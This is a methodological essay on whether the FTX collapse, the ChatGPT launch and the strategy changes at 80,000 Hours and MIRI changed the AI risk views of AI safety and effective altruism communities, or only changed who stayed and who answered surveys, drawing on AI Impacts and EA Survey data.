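Regression to the mean could explain some of the matched respondents' larger fall. Someone in an unusually good mood in December 2022 might have given a high rating and also agreed to be emailed. A year later she would probably be in a more ordinary mood and give a lower rating. If people had been selected for their high ratings alone, and the correlation between their two ratings was 0.7, a group that started 0.4 points above average would fall by about 0.12 points for this reason. The matched group's real decline would then be about 0.29, close to the 0.22 in the full samples. If they had agreed to be emailed because they were happier with the movement in general, there would be little or no regression to the mean.

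The 2022 survey also gives evidence against the idea that dissatisfied people had left the movement. Recent joiners were more satisfied than early joiners, whereas we would expect the early joiners who remained to be especially satisfied if dissatisfied people kept leaving. But early joiners may always have been harder to please, in which case departures could have narrowed the gap without closing it.

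The follow-up also asked what people had stopped doing. About 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, but only 4% had stopped working on any EA projects. Up to a third of these respondents had therefore partly left if membership means using the label, but very few had if it means doing the work. The true rates were probably higher, because the figures only cover people who still cared enough to fill in the questionnaire.

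Among people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% cited FTX as a very important reason, and 16% said the same about too much attention to AI, existential risk or the long-term future. If people with the second complaint leave effective altruism, the remaining members will give AI a higher priority on average. But few of those leaving would have been working on AI safety, so the AI safety field might lose nobody.

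### Who expected to stay

The 2022 survey asked people how likely they were to be involved in the EA community in three years. About 84% said they probably would be, 11% put the chances at about even, and 5% said they probably would not. People who expected to leave may have been less inclined to take the survey, so these figures probably overstate the share who expected to stay.

People who favoured longtermist causes were more likely to expect to stay in the movement. Each person's preference score was their average priority rating for causes such as AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security, minus their average rating for causes such as global poverty and mental health. The correlation between this score and expecting to stay was 0.29 (interval 0.26 to 0.33). If people act on their expectations, departures will shift the movement towards AI risk even if nobody changes their mind about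 it.

A correlation of 0.29 implies a fairly small shift. If both measures follow a bell curve and the 10% of members least likely to stay all leave, the average preference for longtermist causes among the rest would rise by about 0.06 standard deviations. If 30% left, it would rise by about 0.14. These figures are probably too high, because some people who expect to stay will leave and some who expect to leave will stay.

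It is also unclear how much of this pattern FTX caused. The 0.29 includes answers from before the collapse, and it may reflect that people who care most about global poverty felt less at home in a movement increasingly concerned with AI. In the regression described earlier, that would be the coefficient c, the usual link between belief and exit. Evaporative cooling after a shock depends instead on d, the change in that link.

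The evidence is mixed on whether reactions to the collapse differed by cause priority. Rethink Priorities found no significant difference in how far satisfaction had fallen between groups, including those with different cause priorities. But respondents who favoured neartermist causes (mainly global poverty and mental health) were more likely to say the crisis had made them less willing to associate with effective altruism publicly. Those who favoured longtermist causes were less concerned about every aspect of the movement that the survey covered and trusted its main organisations more. They were also more likely to say the crisis had harmed their mental health in the short term, perhaps because more of them had lost money or colleagues.

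The FTX collapse may have made effective altruism somewhat more focused on AI by driving away people who preferred other causes. That doesn't mean it made the AI safety field more worried about AI. A global health researcher who leaves effective altruism was never in the AI safety field, so their leaving doesn't change the field's average level of worry. Someone can also give AI risk top priority while thinking the chance of catastrophe is 5%, if they believe few other people are working on it.

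The two surveys' results on FTX cover satisfaction, trust, behaviour and intentions. They don't show whether the collapse changed anyone's estimate of AI risk, or whether people who left had held lower estimates than those who stayed.

### Comparing grant holders with their peers

A better test would run the exit regression described earlier on people who held FTX grants and on similar people who did not, using estimates of AI risk they gave before November 2022. Asking the same people again a year or more later would show who changed their minds.

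It is hard to find people similar enough to the grant holders to compare them with. The Future Fund's open call drew over 1,700 applications, of which it funded 69. Beckstead and colleagues had hoped to attract entrepreneurs from outside the community, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already working on the fund's favoured topics or involved in effective altruism. Grant holders therefore probably had different beliefs and contacts from other people in the field.

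Applicants who were nearly funded would be a fairer comparison. Commenting on the fund's June update, Parker Whitfill suggested measuring what the grants achieved with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off score. The same method could help measure the effects of losing the grants. It works best when the score decides who gets the money, which it didn't here. The first reviewers gave about 340 applications at least 6 out of 10, but the fund approved only 18% of those. The roughly 280 highly rated applicants who were rejected would make a useful comparison group, but whatever persuaded the fund to reject them could also affect their later careers.

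By the time FTX collapsed, rejected applicants had gone about seven months without FTX money. Suppose 100 people won grants in the spring, 100 similar people narrowly missed out, and 20 in each group would stay in the field only if someone paid them. Those 20 rejected applicants leave by October, and those 20 grant holders leave after FTX fails. A comparison that starts in October shows the collapse driving out 20% of grant holders and none of the remaining rejected applicants, while one that starts in the spring shows both groups losing 20%. Both are correct, but the first measures the effect of losing a grant and the second measures the effect of winning one that later failed. The departures would also affect comparisons of average beliefs. If the 20 who left each group were less worried about AI than the rest, the remaining rejected applicants would be more worried on average than the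 grant holders in October, and the difference would disappear after the collapse without anyone changing their mind.

Comparing FTX grant holders with people funded by someone else avoids this problem, because the second group was still being paid just before the collapse. But most of the obvious candidates for that group depended on Open Philanthropy, which paused new grants the same week and then raised its standard for funding. If the collapse raised the exit rate by 30 percentage points among FTX grant holders and by 12 points among people funded by Open Philanthropy, difference-in-differences would give 18 points. That estimate measures the extra effect of having depended on FTX, so it understates how many people the collapse drove out.

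Researchers could compare grant holders whom FTX had already paid with those still waiting for their money. FTX had chosen everyone in both groups, and they all had its name on their CVs. Those still waiting may have had larger grants or grants paid in instalments, so researchers would need to match people on the size, length and date of their grants.

For people who had been paid, payment dates allow a cleaner comparison. Grants paid in the last three months before the bankruptcy were the most likely to be returned, so someone paid in late August was at greater risk of losing the money than someone paid in late July. Nobody expected the bankruptcy, so neither could have timed their payment around it. But some people felt they ought to return the money even if the law didn't require it, and Open Philanthropy invited applications from anyone who wanted to set their grant aside for FTX's creditors,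 so the July group might have given up money too. The comparison would also be small, because few AI researchers are likely to have been paid within weeks of the cut-off.

The fund gave more than 100 regrantors their own budgets, while over 60 other people could only recommend grants through a simplified form. Beckstead and colleagues say they partly randomised who took part in which programme. A researcher who knew someone with a budget was presumably more likely to receive a grant than one who knew someone without a budget. Comparing researchers with each kind of contact might give a nearly random measure of exposure. But the fund did not publish a list of regrantors, and more than half of them had made no grants by June. Anyone making this comparison would need the fund's records, including which assignments were random.

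### Replacement money and shared disgrace

Replacement funding makes it harder to decide who was exposed. It is safer to count everyone who was owed grant money on 10 November, even if another funder later replaced it. Open Philanthropy chose the projects it thought best, so excluding the people whose grants it replaced would leave those with weaker projects and those who never applied because they had already decided to quit. This approach would estimate the effect of losing an FTX grant when some people could replace it, which will be smaller than the effect of losing all one's funding.

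Researchers who compared FTX grant holders with any other group would miss effects of the scandal that both groups shared, and satisfaction seems to have fallen among all kinds of effective altruists. They could also confuse the effect of losing money with the effect of being associated with Bankman-Fried, because grant holders lost their funding and other people linked them more closely to him. If grant holders left the field at a higher rate, embarrassment might be part of the reason.

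Such a study would also have few participants. The open call produced only 15 grants for AI, and some of the 76 AI grants made by June went to organisations. Even if researchers could question 76 affected people and 76 comparable ones before and after the collapse, the margin of error on the effect on belief would be about 5 percentage points, under the same assumptions as before about how much p(doom) estimates vary. If 40% of grant holders left compared with 15% of the others, the margin of error on that 25-point difference would be about 14 points. The study could detect a difference that large in departures, but it would probably miss a change of 2 or 3 points in average p(doom).

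## Did the ChatGPT launch change minds, or change who was asked?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year AI researchers were giving much earlier dates for human-level AI. The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Few of them work on AI safety, so their answers don't directly show what happened in the safety field. But AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions a few months before the launch and less than a year after it, so its surveys are a useful test of whether comparing two samples can distinguish changes of mind from changes in who was asked.

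### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The main results come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| | June–August 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines could do every job | 2164 | 2116 |
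| Extremely bad outcomes, median probability | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcomes, mean probability | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That sounds much like machines being able to do every job, yet in 2023 the forecast dates for the two were about 70 years apart. The form of the question also affected the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone was by a given year. In 2023 the first half put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away and the second half put it 34 years away, a larger gap than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The difference in wording can't explain that change, though,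 because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random in both years. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Forecasts for nearer milestones changed less. Both surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and respondents in 2023 expected these milestones an average of 1.0 year earlier than respondents in 2022 did. The expected date became earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

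Researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but their estimates of disaster did not rise. The survey asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to give the probability of various long-run effects on humanity, including extremely bad ones such as human extinction. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by 5 points. The fall in the mean is too large to be sampling error, because the margin of error would be under 2 points even if individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points.

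### Could different researchers explain the change?

In 2022 AI Impacts sent its survey to a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 it sent the survey to everyone it could reach who had published at those two or at four other venues. If researchers at the four added venues expected human-level AI sooner, including them would have made the average forecast earlier even if no one had changed their mind.

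The survey's expansion to new venues does not explain the change in forecasts. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 58% of the total, with the rest. The two groups' dates for high-level machine intelligence differed by about three months, so adding the new venues can have moved the overall date by only a month or two. Their dates for the automation of every job differed by 6.3 years, which might account for two or three of the 48 years by which that forecast moved.

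However, the check compares authors in a single year, and the author lists for NeurIPS and ICML also changed between years. AI Impacts defined membership by publication in the previous year, so the 2022 survey went to people who had published in 2021, and the 2023 survey to people who had published in 2022. Someone who published in 2021 and then took a job without publications had left the population by the second survey, and a doctoral student with a first paper in 2022 had entered it.

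If half of the people on the second list were new and the other half still said 2060, the newcomers would have to say 2034, 26 years earlier, for the average to reach 2047. A gap that large should appear in the 2023 survey as a difference between people who were new to AI and people who had worked in it for years, but time in the field had no significant effect on the forecast. The groups in that comparison were small, with between 36 and 65 people each, and someone new to a conference may have worked on the subject for years, but a 26-year gap would still be hard to miss.

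Earlier surveys provide a kind of placebo test, because authors also came and went in those years and the forecast barely moved. AI Impacts found 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed the same two conferences in 2019 and also got 2060, though with a slightly less demanding definition. If six years of ordinary turnover moved the date by one year, fourteen months of it are unlikely to have moved the date by thirteen years.

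Of the personal traits that AI Impacts recorded, where respondents took their first degree made the clearest difference to their forecasts. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia made up about 39% of respondents and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Even if nobody in the 2022 survey had studied in Asia, adding this group in 2023 would have brought the overall forecast forward by only about four years.

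A change in who was willing to answer is harder to rule out, because about five in six of the researchers contacted ignored each survey. After a year of headlines about chatbots, the researchers most impressed by them may have been more willing to answer questions about the future of AI. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in their emails and paying $50 for a response. They also looked up public information on samples of people who had and hadn't replied in 2023. Women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were under-represented among those who replied, but most such traits weren't significantly related to the forecasts.

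We can't tell from this evidence what the people who didn't reply believed, but willingness to reply would have to shift a great deal to produce the change by itself. If half of all researchers said 2035 and half said 2085, the average would be 2060. To bring it down to 2047, the first group would have to become about three times as likely as the second to reply, while the overall response rate hardly changed. That seems unlikely, so most of the thirteen-year change probably came from researchers changing their minds, or at least from researchers thinking differently from similar people a year before.

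### Which forecasts moved most?

If ChatGPT changed researchers' minds, their forecasts about language should have moved more than those about robots and video games. Readers can check this in the survey's appendix, which gives the change for each task among respondents who named a number of years.

By a rough sorting, 11 of the 32 tasks are mainly about language or speech, such as translating, answering questions and writing essays. These moved 2.7 years closer on average, while the other 21 moved 1.1 years closer. People counted years from the day they answered, so about a year of each shift may only reflect the passage of time, but this is the same for every task and doesn't affect the difference between the two groups. Writing a bestseller moved 6.1 years closer (95% interval 2.4 to 9.7), and answering questions that have no settled answer moved 5.0 years closer (1.1 to 8.9). Assembling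 LEGO from instructions, beating professional testers at Atari games and beating the best StarCraft players all moved slightly further away, by amounts that could easily be chance. Seven tasks moved by a statistically significant amount, all of them closer, and five involve language. One of the other two is running a five-kilometre race on two robot legs, which a chatbot provides no evidence about.

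This is a difference-in-differences across questions instead of people, with the non-language tasks as the comparison group. A general shift in who answers, say towards optimists about technology, should affect both kinds of task, so the extra 1.6 years is better evidence of updating than the total. It still assumes that forecasts for both kinds of task would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT, and forecasts about language had already begun to move before its launch. Zhang and colleagues report that the forecast date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 in 2016 to 2034 in 2019, and suggest that advances in language processing may be the reason. More language researchers may also have been publishing by 2022. If they expect AI to master language tasks sooner than roboticists do, their arrival would produce the same pattern.

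### The fall in risk estimates is a weaker case

Selection could more easily explain why the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell. In 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about extinction from AI gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. A sample with more people who had thought little about it would therefore have a lower mean, and a $50 payment is likely to attract people with no particular interest in the subject.

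Completion rates also differed, with 73% of people who started the survey finishing it in 2022 and 95% in 2023. In 2022, 559 of 738 respondents answered the question on extremely bad outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the 179 who didn't answer in 2022 were the least worried, the true mean that year was below 14%. But even if all of them would have answered 0%, the mean would have been 10.6%, so missing answers can explain at most 3.4 points of the 5-point difference, and in practice surely much less.

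Researchers changing their minds could also lower the mean. A researcher who spent 2023 using a polite and mostly obedient chatbot might reasonably have concluded that advanced AI would be easier to control than she had feared. The surveys can't distinguish this from the effect of a less interested sample. The median has also moved without any obvious shock, from 5% in 2016 to 2% in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey and back to 5% in 2022.

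### Forty-nine people asked twice

Unlike the surveys around ChatGPT, Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey also recontacted earlier respondents. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' survey in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave usable answers that could be matched to their earlier ones. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, nobody had recontacted respondents for a forecast of AI progress before.

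The matched researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, while the cross-sections moved from 2058 to 2060 over the same period. (The 2058 figure differs from AI Impacts' 2061 because Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result with their own method.) The 14-year shift was not statistically significant, and the 2019 cross-section used the other definition. An estimate that individuals became 14 years more sceptical, and that the arrival of less sceptical researchers offset 12 of those years, would therefore be mostly noise.

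The more useful lesson for the ChatGPT question is that the panel was too small. With 49 people, it couldn't distinguish a 14-year move from chance, so it would probably also have missed the 13-year move that came later. It was also a little unrepresentative. Only 14% of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, against 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates, so their underrepresentation may explain why the panel's initial estimate was four years later than the full sample's.

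AI Impacts' own records may contain a similar panel. Grace and colleagues say that many researchers had taken an earlier survey and that each person was emailed a private link, but they don't compare anyone's two sets of answers. If half of the 738 respondents from 2022 published again that year, and 24% of them replied in 2023 (the rate in Zhang and colleagues' panel), about 90 people took both surveys. Many questions went only to random subsets, so only about 35 of these people would have given usable dates for high-level machine intelligence both times. The question on extremely bad outcomes went to everyone, so about 65 would have answered it twice. A group that size might just be large enough to detect changes of 5 points if people's answers are fairly stable. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also mentions surveys with questions that match some of Zhang and colleagues',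 which would help anyone trying to follow the same researchers from before 2022.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. A third cross-section can show whether the shift to earlier dates lasted, but repeated cross-sections can't show which individuals changed their forecasts unless someone links their answers across surveys. Repeated panels of experts now exist, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on one survey from spring 2026, but that was more than three years too late to measure the effect of ChatGPT's launch.

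### Effective altruists: higher ratings, fewer respondents

The EA Survey is closer to the AI safety field, though it covers effective altruists in general and measures how much priority they think AI risk should get, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Average ratings of AI risk rose between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, bringing it level with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. In 2024, about 70% of respondents called it a top or near-top priority. Meanwhile, the number of respondents fell 42%, from 3,567 to 2,078.

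This looks like evaporative cooling, but at least three other explanations fit. Members may have raised their ratings after seeing what language models could do, while fewer people responded for an unrelated reason, such as boredom with long questionnaires. People who care most about global poverty may still be effective altruists but have stopped answering surveys from a movement they find too focused on AI. Or the rise may have continued an earlier trend. Rethink Priorities, which runs the survey, had found that support for AI risk as a cause increased across the surveys up to 2020, and it rose again by 2022.

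Ratings of the other causes help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Animal welfare's rating also rose between 2022 and 2024, while the rest stayed flat or fell. ChatGPT gave people no reason to care more about animal welfare, so something besides evidence about AI was probably moving the ratings. The cause may be a change in how engaged the respondents were. Highly engaged effective altruists rate both AI risk and animal welfare higher, so both averages would have risen if less engaged people had stopped answering.

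The simplest version of evaporative cooling, in which less committed people leave and enthusiasts remain, doesn't explain the rise, however. In 2024, working full time on an important problem was the main way of doing good for 42.4% of highly engaged respondents, 11.7% of the less engaged and 28.7% of everyone. These percentages imply that about 55% of respondents were highly engaged. That was also the share in 2022, so it didn't rise even though the survey lost two fifths of its respondents. Engagement is a crude measure, though, and the survey could still have lost highly engaged people who worked on poverty while keeping those who worked on AI.

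Earlier growth in support for AI risk also came only partly from rising engagement. The highly engaged share rose from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, which alone would have raised the average rating, but ratings also rose within both the highly engaged and less engaged groups.

### A panel inside the EA Survey

Turnover among respondents was much larger than the net fall of about 1,500. Most people who take the EA Survey log in or give an email address, so its organisers can recognise them next time. About 3,200 people did so in 2022, and only about 730 of them, or 23%, can be found in the 2024 data. Roughly three fifths of the identifiable respondents in 2024 were new or had not been recognised. With this much turnover, if the people who disappeared had rated AI risk 0.1 points lower than those who stayed, their absence would have raised the average by almost 0.08.

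The organisers have used these links to settle a similar argument about politics. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of respondents who described themselves as left-wing fell and the share on the centre-left grew. Most of this change came from people updating their views, although one reader had thought a mass conversion unlikely and suspected that many left-wingers had quit the movement over its scandals. Left-wing respondents were only slightly more likely to disappear between the surveys (77%) than those on the centre-left (73%) or in the centre (74%). But of the 228 who had been left-wing in 2022 and could be followed, 61 had moved to the centre-left, while only 7 of 292 had moved in the opposite direction.

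The same comparison is possible for AI risk. It would show how far the 730 changed their ratings and how the 2,500 who dropped out had answered in 2022. If ratings on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1 and a person's two answers correlate at 0.7, the margin of error on the average change would be about 0.06 points. That is far more precise than any other estimate available for the period.

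It would still leave some of the question open. People can stop answering a survey without leaving the movement, as the surveys of satisfaction after FTX showed. Only a minority of the 730 would be people who worked on AI safety, and a priority rating doesn't measure how large someone thinks the risk is. Some of the first answers would also come from after the launch, since the 2022 survey was still open in December.

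### Who came in?

Many people probably first considered working on AI safety after trying ChatGPT. Applications to the field's courses and fellowships are an obvious place to look for them, but enrolment is a poor measure of interest when a programme has a fixed number of places. Suppose a fellowship with 60 places gets 400 applications before the launch and 900 after it. The same number of people enter the field through it, so its enrolment figures would suggest that the launch had no effect.

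But the type of person admitted may have changed. Suppose the 400 earlier applicants put the risk of catastrophe at 25% on average, and the 500 additional ones, who are newer to the subject, put it at 10%. The average across all applicants is now about 17%. If the selectors favour applicants who seem most concerned, they can now choose their 60 from a larger pool, and the average fellow may well be more worried than before. The new fellows would then raise the field's average estimate of the risk, even though interest had spread to less worried people.

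FTX's collapse removed grants and scholarships in the same month that ChatGPT began to attract newcomers, so a flat number of entrants could mean that neither event mattered or that their effects offset each other. Programs could separate the two effects better than head counts allow by asking applicants when they first thought seriously about AI risk, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and how they expected to support themselves.

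### A launch that reached everyone

ChatGPT was free and widely reported, so everyone in the AI safety field had almost certainly heard of it by Christmas. That leaves no unexposed members to serve as a comparison group.

The best substitute is probably people's prior familiarity with language models. Someone who had used OpenAI's earlier models for two years learned less from ChatGPT than someone who had only read about them. Suppose members with no experience of such models moved their date for human-level AI from 2050 to 2042, while regular users moved theirs from 2040 to 2037. The launch would seem to have brought the inexperienced group's date forward by an extra five years. The comparison can't show what caused the three-year shift that both groups shared.

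Familiarity has more serious problems as a measure of exposure. People who had used the earlier models were presumably more interested in AI, had read more about it, and may have been revising their forecasts for years, so the two groups were unlikely to be on parallel trends. Familiarity might also make people react more strongly, since an expert who knew how badly the previous model did on some problem could recognise a big improvement that a beginner would take for granted. If experienced users update more because they understand more, and inexperienced users update more because they are more surprised, the difference between the groups could be zero even if the launch changed everyone's forecasts. Researchers would also need to have recorded familiarity before November 2022, because people asked afterwards may exaggerate how early they saw it coming.

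The AI safety field may also have had too few inexperienced people to compare. AI researchers in general vary more in experience. AI Impacts asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, so it could compare the change among language researchers with the change among robotics researchers, for example. It could correct for differences between the two samples with the methods described earlier. But the first survey has only 461 usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, and many areas would have just a few dozen.

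### Nineteen days, and then a crowded spring

FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release were only 19 days apart, so annual surveys capture the effects of both. This matters much more for effective altruists than for AI researchers, most of whom had no stake in FTX or its charity. FTX therefore probably explains little of the thirteen-year change in AI Impacts' forecasts. Subtracting the researchers' change from the effective altruists' change would isolate the effect of FTX only if both groups had reacted to ChatGPT in the same way, and people who had worried about AI for a decade probably reacted differently from people who had been building it.

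The EA Survey was open throughout, so its answers could be split into those from before FTX's collapse, those from the 19 days between the collapse and ChatGPT's release, and those from after the release. Comparing ratings of AI risk in the last two groups would come closest to isolating the launch's effect. The comparison would have to correct for late respondents, who tend to be less engaged and so rate AI risk lower. Most people had also barely tried ChatGPT when the survey closed, so a small difference would be weak evidence of what they thought six months later.

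Much else happened between the ChatGPT launch and October 2023, when AI Impacts repeated its survey. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Later in the year, the Center for AI Safety published a widely signed statement on the risks of AI. Governments had also begun to discuss regulation. Grace and colleagues say the survey followed an eventful year and do not attribute the change to any one event.

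These later events would likely have affected beliefs in different ways. GPT-4 was evidence about what AI can do, while the letters were mainly evidence about what other people thought and may also have made it more respectable to admit worry. If the letters had been the main influence on AI researchers, their estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes should have risen, but they fell. The earlier dates they gave for human-level AI, and the larger changes in their forecasts for language tasks, are more consistent with the influence of new models. But we can't tell how much of the change was due to ChatGPT and how much to GPT-4.

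### An audience before and after a talk

A shorter interval avoids most of these competing events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard University, a couple of hours apart. Its first question, adapted from the AI Impacts survey, asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. If each person's two answers are linked, any change between them must come from that person answering differently. Without the links, the average could also rise because sceptics left before the second questionnaire.

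Before the talk began, the audience's mean estimate was already 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the original question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap to the audience's self-selection, differences between the populations, slight changes in wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress. A talk also differs from a shock because people choose to attend it. But the people who attend a talk on AI risk are plausibly the people who later apply for fellowships. If newcomers to the field are already this worried, entry after a shock could raise the field's average estimate, whereas an influx of typical AI researchers would lower it.

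## Can an organisation's change of strategy serve as a shock?

The FTX collapse and the launch of ChatGPT came from outside most of the AI safety field, but members of the field decide on a change of strategy themselves, often after their views of AI have changed. If an organisation's staff are more worried after the change than they were two years before it, their worry may have caused the new strategy rather than resulted from it.

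People may leave before the event that seems to have driven them out. Suppose ten people argue for a year about whether their organisation should drop a research programme. Three of them lose the argument and resign, and the other seven then vote to drop it. If researchers surveyed the organisation a week before the vote and a year after it, they would find no departures or changes of mind, because these had all happened before the first survey.

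Whether a new strategy counts as a shock depends on the person. It can't be one for the people who chose it. Other staff may be surprised by the outcome, but they have usually heard the arguments, and some will have joined or left because of them. For outsiders, such as people who rely on an organisation for career advice or grants, the decision is much closer to an external event. Even so, they may be reacting to the same news as the organisation's leaders. If a new AI model alarms both a charity's directors and its readers in January, and the charity announces a new strategy in March, the readers will be more worried in April than in December, even if none of them has heard the announcement.

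### 80,000 Hours and the people it advises

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It considered AGI by 2030 plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago".

The organisation's membership had also changed, which may explain some of what sounds like updating. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that its staff grew from 14.7 full-time equivalents in 2020 to 36.8 in 2024, so about three fifths of the 2024 staff would have been new even if nobody had left. Niel Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024, ending a long run of interim arrangements after FTX collapsed. Those arrangements had made ambitious long-term plans difficult, so the timing of the new strategy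 may partly be a delayed effect of the collapse.

An organisation's beliefs can also change without a change in its strategy. The current version of 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) refers to AGI "within the next decade". A footnote explains that the organisation now thinks AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but it has kept the same strategy.

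The change was mostly external to the people seeking advice. Stricter selection for one-to-one advice could affect who enters the AI safety field, although 80,000 Hours was already turning away a growing share of applicants.

| Year | Applications for advice | Advising calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
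| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

Comparing 2024 with 2025 could easily make the new strategy look responsible for a decline that began three years earlier. The review reports that a higher bar for applicants cut the number of calls by about 20%, but its forecast for 2025 is about 1,400 calls, more than in 2024. The total may have risen because advisers were also approaching promising people themselves, as they had begun to do with those who could contribute to AI safety soon. In that case, the total would not show a change in who received advice.

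Some people who ask for advice about global health presumably come away interested in AI. If advisers speak to fewer of them, the AI safety field will gain fewer newcomers who needed persuading, and its entrants may be more worried about AI on average. The organisation's new videos could have the opposite effect by reaching people who had never thought about AI. The first long video, about a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. In the same year, 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million because an analysis had found its advertisements less cost-effective than the organisation wanted. Any of these decisions could cause a change in the number or type of entrants in 2025.

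EA Survey respondents who weren't influenced by 80,000 Hours are a reasonable comparison group. In 2024, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in effective altruism. Researchers could check whether these people changed their ratings of AI risk more after March 2025 than the other respondents did, using only people whose answers can be linked across surveys. But someone who read the website in 2016 may never look at it now, which would make the estimated effect too small. The two groups' ratings may also have been changing at different rates before March 2025, because 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016.

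Comparing groups within the organisation's audience might be more informative. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, while the podcast covered many subjects, so the new strategy was a bigger change for regular listeners than for people seeking advice.

A commenter named Rocky feared that promising people would find it harder to get into work on other causes, and wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its broad programme and launch the AI work under another name. A staff member replied that the older material would stay online, and that without a focus on AI the organisation might miss audiences it had never reached. Both could be right, because the new audiences the staff member had in mind were not the people Rocky was worried about.

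There is little evidence about the staff. The review reports more energy and excitement since the change, but it warns that its framing is more positive than it would otherwise be, and people who disliked the change enough to leave would no longer be there to lower morale. One person who did leave, Alex Holness-Tofts, had built the organisation's automated headhunting product. According to MATS's short profile *Alex Holness-Tofts*, he went on to the UK AI Security Institute and then co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research. The profile gives no reason for the move, but he stayed in the field.

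### MIRI and the researchers it let go

MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. That date is too late to mark the change for its staff, because MIRI had already changed its strategy during 2023. By May 2024 it described its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* attributes the organisation's change of strategy to two changes of belief: it had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI. The pessimism had been building for years. In December 2020, Nate Soares, then one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The hope was newer, and came from how seriously the public and policymakers took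 extinction warnings in 2023.

According to MIRI's announcement of its new strategy, the release of ChatGPT helped to widen public discussion, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. The launch of ChatGPT therefore helped to cause the change of strategy, so the two can't be counted as independent shocks.

In autumn 2023, MIRI also asked most of its researchers how long it would take for AGI to arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. MIRI did not publish the number of respondents, but if there were ten and the outlier left, the mean would fall to 10.4 years even if nobody revised their forecast. In a group this small, one resignation could therefore be mistaken for a change in the group's beliefs.

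Staff could disagree with the strategy without disagreeing about the danger. One staff member added a dissenting note to the announcement, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments to regulators and AI companies would achieve more than public campaigning. Someone who resigned for that reason might think catastrophe just as likely as the colleagues who stayed did.

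MIRI then parted ways with its Agent Foundations team in June 2024. The team studied the theory of intelligent agents, including when a self-modifying AI will keep the properties that make it safe. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost confidence that such work would produce significant results in time. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both.

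One of those researchers, Abram Demski, described the experience in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). The process that led to the decision and the later search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, so the end of the team can't have been a complete surprise. He had been out of work for a little over a month and was asking readers to fund him directly. He expected to continue the same research, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised.

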